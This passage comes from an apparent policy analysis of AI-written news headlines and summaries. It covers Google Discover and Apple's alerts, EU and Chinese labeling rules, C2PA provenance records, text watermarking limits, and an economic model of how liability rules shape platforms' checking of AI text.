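It is less clear whether the opt-out rules cover headlines in Discover. Google's list includes "AI Overviews in Discover" but does not mention the headlines. Since those headlines open an AI summary, opting out probably removes an outlet's articles from the cards. But in its notes the CMA describes the services it has in mind as producing a substantial amount of text in response to users' queries. A Discover headline is only a few words long and appears without a query. Google could therefore argue that the headlines fall outside the rules, although the binding text is broader.

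### The European proceedings

The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Others have since complained, most recently five French organizations representing magazines, trade titles, online news sites and digital marketing businesses, which announced their complaint on October 29, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures. The table shows how far each proceeding deals with false text.

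| Proceeding | Main subject | False text under an outlet's name |
|---|---|---|
| Commission investigation, December 2025 | Fair payment and a real opt-out | Not a stated concern |
| European Publishers Council to the Commission, February 2026 | Consent, payment and copyright | At most a side issue |
| Italian regulator to the Commission, April 2026 | Media pluralism and transparency | Yes, as a general risk |
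| French newspapers to the national competition authority, August 2026 | Google's 2022 commitments on negotiating with publishers | Not a stated concern |
| Five French organizations to the Commission, October 2026 | Visibility, traffic, business models and control | Not a stated concern |

The emphasis on money is understandable, because competition law deals with the abuse of market power, and a false headline is not obviously such an abuse. The European Publishers Council's *Executive Summary* (2026) accuses Google of replacing publishers' journalism with its own answers. The council also argued that opting out of AI meant losing search visibility, but that point is weaker now than it was in February because Google has introduced the separate switch.

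The Italian request instead relies on the Digital Services Act. Italian newspaper publishers had complained about lost traffic and about errors and inventions in AI answers that readers can't easily check. Google replied that people and automated systems both verify the answers. AGCOM was not fully satisfied and asked the Commission to assess the features under the articles that require very large search engines to reduce systemic risks and explain how they recommend content. The German regulator had sent a similar request. If the Commission agrees, it could make Google reduce errors across the whole service, but an outlet complaining about one false headline would still have to take it up with Google.

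## AI labels and records of origin

If an outlet can't get a false text corrected, it can at least hope that readers will know who wrote it. A useful label has to state which words an AI wrote, whose AI it was, and that the outlet named beside the text did not approve those words. Few labels include all three facts, and the European law that now mandates labels on some AI text doesn't require them to.

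### What a useful label says

The "Generated with AI" notice in Discover appears inside Google's summary, so a reader can't be sure that it also covers the headline. It also doesn't name Google, so beside PCMag's picture it can look like a notice about PCMag's own AI. Apple's "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" label shows which words it covers and names the company, but doesn't show whether the BBC agreed. Since the BBC began supplying Siri AI, a reader has more reason to assume that it did.

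A complete label for Google's false headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" could be "Headline by Google's AI, not approved by PCMag", which is three words longer than the headline. "Google AI headline, not PCMag's" would fit in the same space as the headline and work nearly as well. Google designed the card and decided how long its headlines should be, so it could make room for a label even on a phone screen.

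A publisher can approve the use of its reporting or the wording of an AI answer, and a label should be about the wording. The BBC has agreed to let Apple use its reporting in Siri AI's answers, but nobody at the BBC checks each answer before a user hears it. A fair label would be "Written by Apple's AI from BBC reports."

Invented articles need a label that distinguishes words the software retrieved from words it generated. A general AI notice is not enough, because the reader already knows that an AI is replying. When Cohere's model presented a made-up text as a Fort Worth Star-Telegram article, such a notice would not have corrected the mistake of thinking that the AI was copying a real one. Software that has fetched a page can compare its output with that page. If it has fetched nothing, it should not offer an article.

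### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates two duties that matter for text. One applies to the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and the other to the "deployer", which uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. Google is both provider and deployer for its Discover headlines, and PCMag is neither.

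Providers must mark AI output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. The duty doesn't cover standard editing or changes that leave the meaning of the input substantially intact. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt spellchecking and translation, but not summaries or substantial rewriting. A rewritten headline therefore seems to need a mark. But the Commission also exempts very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, and Google could argue that a headline of four or five words is closer to a caption than to a summary.

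Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest must tell readers when AI has generated or altered it. The Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user doesn't count. "Public interest" covers politics, public administration, health, consumer safety, and economic or cultural developments that people may debate.

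Under these definitions, the Apple alerts, which drew the most attention to the problem, probably fall outside the duty to inform readers. Each summary appeared on one person's phone, so Apple had not published it in the Commission's sense. It is also unclear whether Apple is the deployer, since the phone's owner turns the feature on and the law doesn't treat private users as deployers. Even if Apple had published the false line about Rafael Nadal, his sexual orientation is hardly a matter of public interest.

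The duty to inform readers has applied since August 2, 2026. The marking duty took effect the same day for new systems, but providers of systems already on the market had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The EU published the amending law that granted this extension on July 24. Both duties now apply in full. The table shows how they would probably affect the main kinds of display in the EU. No authority or court seems to have ruled on any of these, and most of the reported Discover headlines appeared in the United States.

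| Display | Machine-readable mark | Notice to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's summary of news alerts | Required in principle, but too short for current methods | Probably not required |
| Google's headline in Discover | The same | Required on matters of public interest, if the same headline reaches many people |
| AI Overview in search | Required, and feasible if the text is long enough | Unclear, since it depends on whether the overview counts as published |
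| Chatbot's answer to one user | Required, and feasible if the text is long enough | Not required for the text, but users must know that they are dealing with an AI |
| Outlet's own AI summary, checked by an editor | Required of the company that supplies the AI system | Not required |

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, so PCMag could report an unlabeled headline without proving that readers were confused. National regulators handle most complaints, but the Commission's AI Office handles those about systems a company builds on its own model, such as Google's. PCMag would not receive the fine, and the authorities would examine the missing label, not the false headline.

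### Borrowing another party's editor

The last row of the table depends on an exception. A deployer doesn't have to disclose AI text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. PCMag's editors reviewed its drone story, and PCMag is responsible for what it publishes. Google might therefore question whether its headline for that story needs a notice.

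Google has a narrow argument that PCMag's editorial responsibility is enough, because the Act requires "a natural or legal person" to hold that responsibility and doesn't specify the deployer. But the AI-generated text itself must have been reviewed, and Google's model wrote the headline after PCMag's editors had reviewed the article.

The European Commission reaches the same result in its guidelines. If an AI changes or reformulates a text after an editor has approved it, the new version counts as AI-generated and the exception no longer applies. The Commission also expects the reviewer to check facts and to have authority to approve, alter or reject the text. PCMag had no such authority over the headline. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, but on this point the guidelines follow the Act's text closely.

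A platform could rely on another party's editor in a narrower case. Suppose a news agency uses AI to write short summaries, has its editors check each one, accepts responsibility for them, and licenses them to Google. Google would be displaying words that a responsible person had approved. It could no longer rely on that approval if its own software shortened the summaries again.

Google could instead have its own staff review the headlines. It would then have to accept editorial responsibility for them, and the Commission wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be easy to find. Accepting that responsibility would make it harder for Google to claim the hosting exemption, because the law's preamble excludes information developed under a service's own editorial responsibility. Having another AI check the headlines would be cheaper, but the Commission doesn't accept automated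 review.

### What the Code of Practice asks for text

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), distinguishes text inside a file, such as a PDF, from "free-form" text, such as the words on a website or in a chat. A file must carry both signed data about its origin and an invisible watermark, a pattern in the content itself that software can detect. Free-form text needs only the watermark because it can't carry attached data.

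Even the watermark is not required for "very short text", currently anything under 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 English words. Every headline and almost every alert is shorter than that. The European Commission's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), listed very short texts as an open problem, partly because marking them would reduce their quality. The final version exempts them.

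The main element of the visible label is the letters "AI". Readers must be able to recognize the label at once, without taking any action, so Google's notice behind "See more" would fail. Companies may add whether the AI generated or modified the text. The drafters don't require the label to name the company. They state that its purpose is to reveal the artificial origin of content, not to tell people how far to trust it.

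The EU also offers free icons. According to its guidance, reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the basic icon did better on every measure in user tests when a few words accompanied it. The guidance lists AI-generated news summaries as a use for the "fully generated" icon. But beside PCMag's picture, that icon could mislead readers in the same way as Google's current notice.

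According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organizations had signed one or both parts of the code by November 18. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed the part on marking. Neither Google nor Apple is on the list for the part on visible labels, although several Lithuanian and Greek news sites are. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 50 and can expect more questions from regulators about how it does so.

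Signing the code's part on labels would bring some duties that outlets would find useful. The law firm PLMJ's summary, *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), mentions a channel for reporting labeling errors and a commitment to fix them quickly. According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), media companies that sign get an easier route to the exception because they may rely on their existing editorial procedures.

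### China's rules

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025, under measures that its internet regulator issued with three other agencies. Services that generate text must show a visible notice at the beginning or end of the text, in another suitable place, or beside the text on the screen. Files must also carry hidden data with the AI service provider's name or code and a number for the item.

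The Chinese rules go further than the EU's in two respects. They require the hidden data to identify the company, whereas the European code only encourages providers to include this information. They also require platforms that distribute other people's content to check for the hidden data and label what they find, using weaker wording when they only suspect that an AI was involved. In the EU, the Commission only encourages such platforms to preserve marks.

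A Chinese label has to indicate that AI generated the text. In both places, though, the visible notice doesn't have to name the AI's owner or state whether a credited newspaper approved the words. The hidden data is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies a sentence.

### A signed record for one headline

A provenance record could supply the details that an "AI" label leaves out. The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which the BBC, Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. Google joined its steering committee in 2024.

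Under this standard, software that creates or changes an item adds a "manifest" listing what the software did, whether a generative model was involved, and which earlier items ("ingredients") were used. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and the company adds a digital signature. Anyone can later use software to recompute the hash and check the signature. If both checks pass, the reader knows who signed the record and that the content is unchanged. The signature doesn't show that the content is true.

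No such record seems to exist for the drone headline. In words, it would read roughly like this:

1. PCMag published an article on US restrictions on foreign drones. Signed by PCMag.
2. Google's software selected this article and several named articles from other outlets as inputs. Signed by Google.
3. Google's language model wrote the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" from those inputs, at a stated time in January 2026. Signed by Google.
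4. Google's software placed the headline above PCMag's picture and link. Signed by Google.

PCMag's signature covers only its article, not anything added later. The lack of a PCMag signature on the headline would show that PCMag did not approve it, so the standard doesn't need an entry for disapproval. But as long as almost all text is unsigned, readers can infer very little from a missing signature, so Google would have to state what the record shows in a plain sentence on the card.

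The record would be more useful to PCMag than to readers. Outsiders can only suspect that Google's model picked up the error from other outlets' misleading stories, and the list of inputs would show whether it did. PCMag would also have proof of what the card showed, which is otherwise hard to get because the feed differs for each person.

The weakness is that Google would write most of the record. A signature stops others from changing an entry, but the signer can still leave out an input or describe a rewrite as "formatting". If a company signed a false entry, that entry would at least be evidence against it.

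### Why short text is hard

Records of origin work best for photographs and documents, because the data travels inside the file. Copying a headline into a message copies only the text. Data can be hidden in invisible characters between the letters, but apps often strip these out, and retyping the headline removes them. A screenshot also loses the original record. The false BBC alerts spread as screenshots, so a visible label on the same line as the text would have been the part of any labeling system most likely to survive.

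Watermarks are meant to mark text as AI-generated through its choice of words. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland proposed a method in which each token determines a secret split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, and the model slightly favors green tokens when choosing the next one. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that has the secret rule for the split can count the green tokens. Google uses a related method, SynthID, for text from Gemini.

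The count of green tokens is only convincing in a long text. In 200 tokens written by a person, about 100 will be green by chance, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 15 or so. A count of 150 practically rules out chance. The headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" has five words. If each word is one token, a human-written headline of this length has a 1 in 32 chance of being entirely green. If a newspaper published 300 such headlines a day, a detector would wrongly attribute about nine of them to AI, even if it flagged only headlines that were entirely green.

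Strengthening the watermark doesn't help much, because the model has few words to choose from in a headline. It has to name the country, the product and the event. If "ban" is a red word, meaning one the watermark discourages, the model must either use it and weaken the mark or choose a worse word. The code's drafters were concerned about this loss of quality.

A plain log would work better. Bontcheva and colleagues describe logging, which means storing the exact output for later lookup, as an option that suits text. They don't consider it sufficient by itself, but it is the only measure the code calls for when a text is under 200 tokens. Google could keep a list of its AI headlines that outlets can search, with the time and linked article for each. Privacy would be a minor problem for a headline that many people saw. A central log of Apple's summaries, however, would reveal which alerts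 each phone owner had received. That log would have to stay on the phone, where it could still help the owner report an error.

The law seems to misjudge what is difficult about labeling these displays. Watermarks and detectors help people identify text whose origin nobody admits. Google and Apple know which words their AI has just written and control the screen where they appear, so they can put their names on the text without detection technology.

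### Whether a correct label should change liability

If Apple's alert about Nadal had been accurately labeled "Written by Apple's AI, not approved by the BBC", the statement about him would still have been false. People disagree about whether such a label should reduce Apple's liability.

The European Commission writes that a label should not affect whether content is illegal, which depends only on the law that makes it so. Companies that sign the labeling code also acknowledge that labeling doesn't exempt them from other laws. The firm Grünecker nevertheless reads the code as support for "managed responsibility", in which platforms run good procedures and are not treated like publishers. Grünecker wrote this a month before the guidelines appeared, and it partly confuses the code with a separate one for general-purpose AI models.

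The main argument for giving labels legal weight is that they change what a text communicates. A careful reader takes "an AI's guess at the news" less seriously than "the BBC reports", and defamation generally depends on what a reasonable reader would understand. The Georgia court in *Walters* relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings for this reason. Also, if a clear label brings no advantage in court, a company's lawyers might prefer a vague one.

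A label, however, is an arrangement between the platform and the reader. It can fairly pass some risk to a reader who chooses convenience over checking, such as one who makes a bad bet on the darts. Nadal made no such choice, but he is harmed if readers believe the line about him, and the experiments on labels suggest that most would believe it even with a label.

Labels also cost very little to add. If a label were a complete defense, every platform would label every text and have little legal reason to check any of them. A warning that appears on both accurate and false summaries can't help readers tell them apart.

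The effect of an AI label should probably depend on who is suing. If the label is as prominent as the outlet's name and identifies the real writer, it should defeat most of the outlet's complaint about false designation of origin. It should not be a defense against a claim by the person the text describes, but it could reduce the damages if the platform shows that fewer people believed the statement because of it.

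Making bad labels costly would address the worry about incentives. A court could treat a hidden or ambiguous notice as a reason to award higher damages, particularly if the platform displayed the outlet's name in large type and left its own name off the card.

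## How the allocation of responsibility changes what platforms deploy

Google and Apple bear only part of the damage their AI text causes, so they have less reason to check it than the BBC or Rafael Nadal would like. A simple model used by lawyers and economists who study accidents predicts that a platform will pay for checking only up to the losses it bears itself. The model also helps show which legal rules would change that.

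### The cheapest cost avoider

From the 1960s, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should focus less on who was at fault for an accident and instead make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he wanted to keep down the combined cost of injuries and preventing them, as well as the costs of spreading losses and running the legal system.

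The platform is almost certainly the cheapest cost avoider for a rewritten headline. The outlet doesn't see the headline before readers do. The person described knows best whether it is true, but is often the last to hear of it. Readers could check the headline against the article, but thousands would then repeat a comparison the platform could make once. The argument is a little weaker for Apple's summaries, since each has only one reader, but software on the phone can still compare two short texts faster than the phone's owner can.

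A platform has some reason to protect its own users, who may leave, but very little to protect people who never joined. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that the case for liability is strongest when the victims are "involuntary bystanders". The headline about Nadal, for example, would have caused him the same problem even if he had never owned an iPhone. The paper mostly discusses platforms that host other people's fraud or abuse, where the wrongdoer may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Its argument is stronger for AI headlines, because the platform wrote the text.

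Outlets are somewhere between users and bystanders. They can leave Google's AI features, but leaving has downsides. Google may lose little when an outlet's reputation suffers. Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* quotes a cofounder of an industry newsletter who sees a growing sentiment that Google "is not a partner but a competitor".

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A platform rewrites headlines and makes 10,000 errors a year, each doing €20 of damage on average. The platform bears €5 of this through bad publicity and lost users, and outlets, readers and the people described bear the other €15. Checking every headline against its article would cost €100,000 a year and remove 80% of the errors. Compared with showing outlets' own headlines, the feature is worth €120,000 a year to the platform and €70,000 to readers.

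Without checks, the feature provides €190,000 of value and does €200,000 of damage, a net loss of €10,000. With checks, the damage falls to €40,000, and the feature produces a net gain of €50,000 across all parties after the cost of checking. Each prevented error costs €12.50 in checks and avoids €20 of damage, but a platform that loses only €5 per error would spend more on checks than it saved.

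The table compares four legal rules. It assumes that the platform does whatever is most profitable, and that everyone who is entitled to compensation receives it. The last two columns give the combined gain or loss for all parties. Compensation doesn't affect that total, because it only moves money between them.

| Rule | Platform's cost of running the feature | What it does | Total | Total if the feature is worth €150,000 to the platform |
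|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | €50,000 unchecked, €110,000 checked | Runs it unchecked | –€10,000 | +€20,000 (unchecked) |
| Liability only for the 5% of errors that people report | €57,500 unchecked, €111,500 checked | Runs it unchecked | –€10,000 | +€20,000 (unchecked) |
| Strict liability for every error | €200,000 unchecked, €140,000 checked | Withdraws it | €0 | +€80,000 (checked) |
| Duty to check, with no liability for the errors that remain | €110,000 checked | Runs it with checks | +€50,000 | +€80,000 (checked) |

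Under strict liability, the platform would drop this useful feature because it would have to pay for all the damage but would receive none of the €70,000 that readers gain. Spier and Van Loo make the same point with another example. Content that costs bystanders 40, benefits users by 15 and earns the platform 30 is worth keeping, but a platform that has to pay 40 will remove it. They suggest setting damages at the net harm of 25, which is the bystanders' loss minus the users' benefit.

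That solution would not work in the invented example. Once the platform checks its headlines, readers gain €70,000 and outsiders lose €30,000, so the formula would have courts pay the platform €40,000. Making the platform pay a fixed share of outsiders' losses doesn't work either. The platform will check its headlines only if its share is more than half, but even at half, the feature costs it €125,000 with or without checks. That is more than the feature is worth, so the platform would drop it. A duty to check avoids this problem because the platform can keep the feature once it has checked its headlines.

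The ranking changes if the feature is worth €150,000 to the platform. Strict liability then produces the same total as a duty to check, and it also compensates the people harmed by the 2,000 remaining errors. The unchecked feature now does more good than harm overall. A platform could cite this in its defense, but outsiders still lose €150,000.

A duty to check can also lead a platform to keep a feature that should end. If readers gained only €10,000 and the feature was again worth €120,000 to the platform, the checked feature would leave everyone together €10,000 worse off. The platform would still run it, because it would make €10,000 after paying for checks. Under strict liability, it would drop the feature. This may well be the case for Discover, since a four-word headline can't save readers much time compared with the outlet's own. AI Overviews probably save readers more time.

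*Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that strict liability and negligence both lead platforms to take efficient precautions, but can differ in how many people use the service. If the service is free, like Discover, and the victims are bystanders, like Nadal, the paper's model predicts equal use under both rules. The choice of rule therefore matters less for features profitable enough to keep running under either.

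### When few people claim

The table overstates the effect of strict liability, because most people harmed by a false headline will never claim compensation. If only 5% of errors led to compensation, strict liability would cost the platform the same €57,500 as the rule for reported errors, and the platform would still not check its headlines. Courts would have to award more than ten times the actual loss in those few cases to make checking cheaper. American courts can sometimes award punitive damages, which German law does not provide for. Spier and Van Loo cite the argument that such damages are justified where injurers would otherwise escape liability.

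A duty to check has the same weakness. Skipping the checks saves the platform €60,000, so someone must be able to make it pay more than that for a breach. A few individual claims worth €7,500 in total are too small. A regulator that examined the whole feature could impose a large enough fine. The fines threatened in the Munich order apply only to listed claims about two companies.

Cheaper checks would reduce the need for law. If the checks cost less than €40,000, the platform in the example would make them even without liability, because they would reduce its own losses by more than they cost.

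### What platforms have done

Platforms don't publish figures like these, so outsiders can test the model only against what platforms do. The model predicts that a platform with little exposure will run its feature without adequate checks, which fits most of the Discover cases. But it is hard to show that a change in liability caused any particular change in what a platform does.

| Change | Reported cause | Role of the law |
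|---|---|---|
| Apple withdraws news summaries, January 2025 | Complaints from the BBC and press groups | No court order or known lawsuit |
| Google relaxes the length limit on Discover headlines, by January 2026 | None given | Unproven; journalists had ridiculed the short headlines |
| Google says a product based on its Search title test would not use a generative model, March 2026 | None given | The Munich ruling came two months later |
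| Some AI Overviews warn readers not to confuse the Munich publishers with another company, after February 2026 | Google credits machine learning | Possible, since the publishers' lawyers had complained |
| Google lets sites opt out of its AI features, June 2026 | The British regulator required it | Clear |
| Google turns off a Discover experiment in which links to sources did not work, October 2026 | Google says the links failed because of a bug | None known |

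Google's Rajan Patel explained the last change in a post on X, which Search Engine Journal reported. His may well be the whole explanation, since an experiment can fail for ordinary technical reasons.

Apple's withdrawal fits the model even without a court ruling. Viral screenshots raised the share of the damage that Apple bore itself, at least for news. Apple kept the summaries for private messages, where usually only a few people see a mistake. Google faced similar ridicule over Discover but kept its AI headlines. It may have had more to lose by withdrawing them, because Discover earns advertising money directly, though outsiders can't confirm this.

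The opt-out is the clearest case of law changing a product. The regulator's order specified what Google had to build, so Google didn't have to estimate how many people might sue. But such an order covers only what the regulator thought of, and the British rules contain little about accuracy.

Platforms could most simply avoid both checks and liability by showing outlets' own headlines word for word. This costs almost nothing, adds no errors, and keeps the platform's best argument for a safe harbor. No platform seems to have returned to verbatim headlines for legal reasons, which is some evidence that Google does not yet expect its AI-written headlines to cost it much in court.

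Checks that run before AI text is displayed are hard to observe, and outsiders can't tell how many errors Google's checks catch. If other German courts follow the Munich ruling on feasible checks, a company that skips such checks in Germany takes a legal risk.

### After the German rulings

No public evidence shows that Google became more cautious in Germany after the Munich ruling, as it should have if liability strongly affected what it deploys. *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026), published on November 30, describes an internal roadmap for an AI-driven feed that could tell people about events even when nobody has written about them.

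That plan would change who is responsible. If no outlet covered an event, Google would have no outlet to name, so nobody would wrongly blame PCMag. But Google would have no article to check the text against and no outside author to point to when it asked for a safe harbor. A company that worried greatly about liability would probably not prioritize the plan.

Still, this is weak evidence that liability has no effect. The ruling is provisional, and The Decoder expects Google to cite the contrary Berlin decision in its appeal. Google has little reason to redesign a product while it has a fair chance of winning the appeal. It may also consider Discover safer than AI Overviews, the product at issue in the Munich case.

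Library Learning Space (2026) reported that the British opt-out rule and the Munich ruling came in the same week in June. If Google's overviews in Britain became more careful over the summer, it would be hard to tell whether the rule or the ruling caused the change.

A better test would compare the AI Overviews shown for searches of people's and companies' names in Germany and Austria, before and after the ruling. The two countries share a language, but only Germany had the ruling. If AI Overviews became rarer or blander in Germany alone, liability would be the likely cause. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

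### Contract terms and insurance

A platform can also reduce its exposure by contract. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that six AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, offered European consumers in November 2025. None promised accurate answers, and all disclaimed warranties. The terms also made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the company's rules, although users have no control over the model. Pandit and colleagues consider these terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law.

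If the terms are enforceable, they reduce what the platform expects to pay its own users. In the invented example, readers would then bear more of the €15. The terms can't bind Nadal as the subject of an alert, because he never accepted them in that role, but they can weaken his case indirectly if, as in *Walters*, they gave the reader a reason to doubt the text.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract can divide a loss between a model's supplier and the company that uses it, but allocates nothing to the person harmed. It also warns that when several parties could each reduce a risk, any party the law does not hold liable will tend to invest too little in reducing it.

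Making the supplier liable as well would not necessarily help. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), extra liability for a model's supplier gives companies a direct reason to spend more on safety, but it also lowers their profits, which reduces what they can spend. In one version of the paper's economic model, the supplier charges its customers higher fees and nobody's safety spending changes. A newspaper that rents a model to summarize its own articles could therefore pay for the supplier's liability without getting a more accurate model.

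Insurance weakens customers' incentive to check their output when the insurer pays for every error and charges everyone the same, but it can strengthen that incentive when customers who check pay lower premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far.

Insurance coverage for generative AI may be narrowing. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced forms that let them exclude generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One form removes coverage for "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation, when it arises from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest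 in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, who had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms.

The exclusions will hardly affect Google or Apple, which can pay large judgments themselves. The standard general liability policy already excludes most such claims against search companies and publishers. The new exclusions matter more to, say, a retailer that puts a chatbot on its website. Without insurance, the retailer has a stronger reason to check what the chatbot writes, but it may be unable to pay someone the chatbot defames. There is no sign yet that an exclusion has caused a company to withdraw AI text.

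### Would platforms remove too much?

The German lawyers' fear of an AI that avoids all criticism has a parallel in economic work on platforms that host other businesses. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) considers platforms where some businesses harm users and cannot pay for all the damage. A platform with no liability doesn't screen these businesses at all, while one that has to cover everything they can't pay may screen too much, because it ignores the profits of those it blocks. Hua and Spier therefore recommend partial liability in some cases.

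Copyright filters show the risk of excessive filtering. Spier and Van Loo note that many people accuse YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted material in videos, of flagging too much. People who post lawful videos can lose advertising income as a result.

When Google decides not to rewrite a headline, the feed can still show the outlet's headline and article as written, so nobody is silenced. However, Google might rewrite only harmless stories and give those more space, which would make accurate reports of misconduct less prominent. Requiring platforms to show the outlet's own headline whenever they are unsure about a rewrite would remove most of this risk.

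The objection is stronger for AI Overviews because no ready-made answer would replace them. Someone checking for a scam would have to read through a list of links, and some people would give up and send the money. The harm to these readers is a good reason to prefer a duty to check over strict liability for combined answers.

### Small companies

Checking can be expensive for a small company relative to its size. Suppose its feature is a tenth the size of the one in the example, with 1,000 errors a year, and checking still costs €100,000. The checks would prevent only €16,000 of damage, so no sensible court would require them. Without them, the feature does €20,000 of damage and is worth only €19,000 to the company and its readers. Shutting it down would be a small improvement, and strict liability would lead the company to do so. If the cost of checking falls in proportion to the number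 of headlines, as it should for automated checks, the small company is in the same position as the large one.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes joint and several liability for harm from generative AI, a stricter rule that lets a victim collect the whole loss from any negligent company, even if others share the blame. Its authors accept that this could slow down small and medium-sized developers, but think better incentives to prevent and insure against harm outweigh this drawback. Their experiments with mock jurors suggest that juries would be unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just to make sure the victim gets paid.

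The proposal would matter most if a small app displayed text from a large company's model and both had been careless. The victim could then collect from the large company. The proposal would be harder on a small company whose supplier had disappeared or couldn't pay, because the small company might have to pay the supplier's share too.

### Can courts judge whether checks are adequate?

A duty to check is only useful if someone can decide how much checking is enough. A well-known starting point in American courts is Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In the example, checks costing €100,000 would prevent €160,000 of damage, so a platform that skipped them would be negligent under this test.

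Real courts don't have these numbers. Spier and Van Loo warn that comparing what a business did with what it should have done is difficult, and note that strict liability avoids the comparison. They expect strict liability to produce more but simpler lawsuits. For typical platform harms that reasonable care can prevent, they think a fault-based rule could be enough. They also want courts to consider what a platform is capable of rather than whether it has checked before, so that a company can't protect itself by never checking.

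Rewritten headlines are easier to judge than most platform conduct because they can be compared with the articles. Suppose the 10,000 errors in the example came from 500,000 headlines. In a random sample of 2,000, an expert would expect about 40 errors if the platform made no checks and about eight if it did, so a judge could usually tell which was the case. The expert would need a log of the headlines. With Apple, an expert could instead run a fixed set of alerts through the phone's software.

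Outside standards could also help. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting AI developers from some lawsuits if they join a private oversight system. It mainly discusses harm caused by users who misuse a model, but suggests that the protection could extend to all tort claims as a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. For rewritten text, a presumption would be much better than full immunity. A court would presume that a platform had taken reasonable care if its checks passed an independent test, but a claimant such as James Keene could still rebut that presumption by showing that the platform had ignored his complaints.
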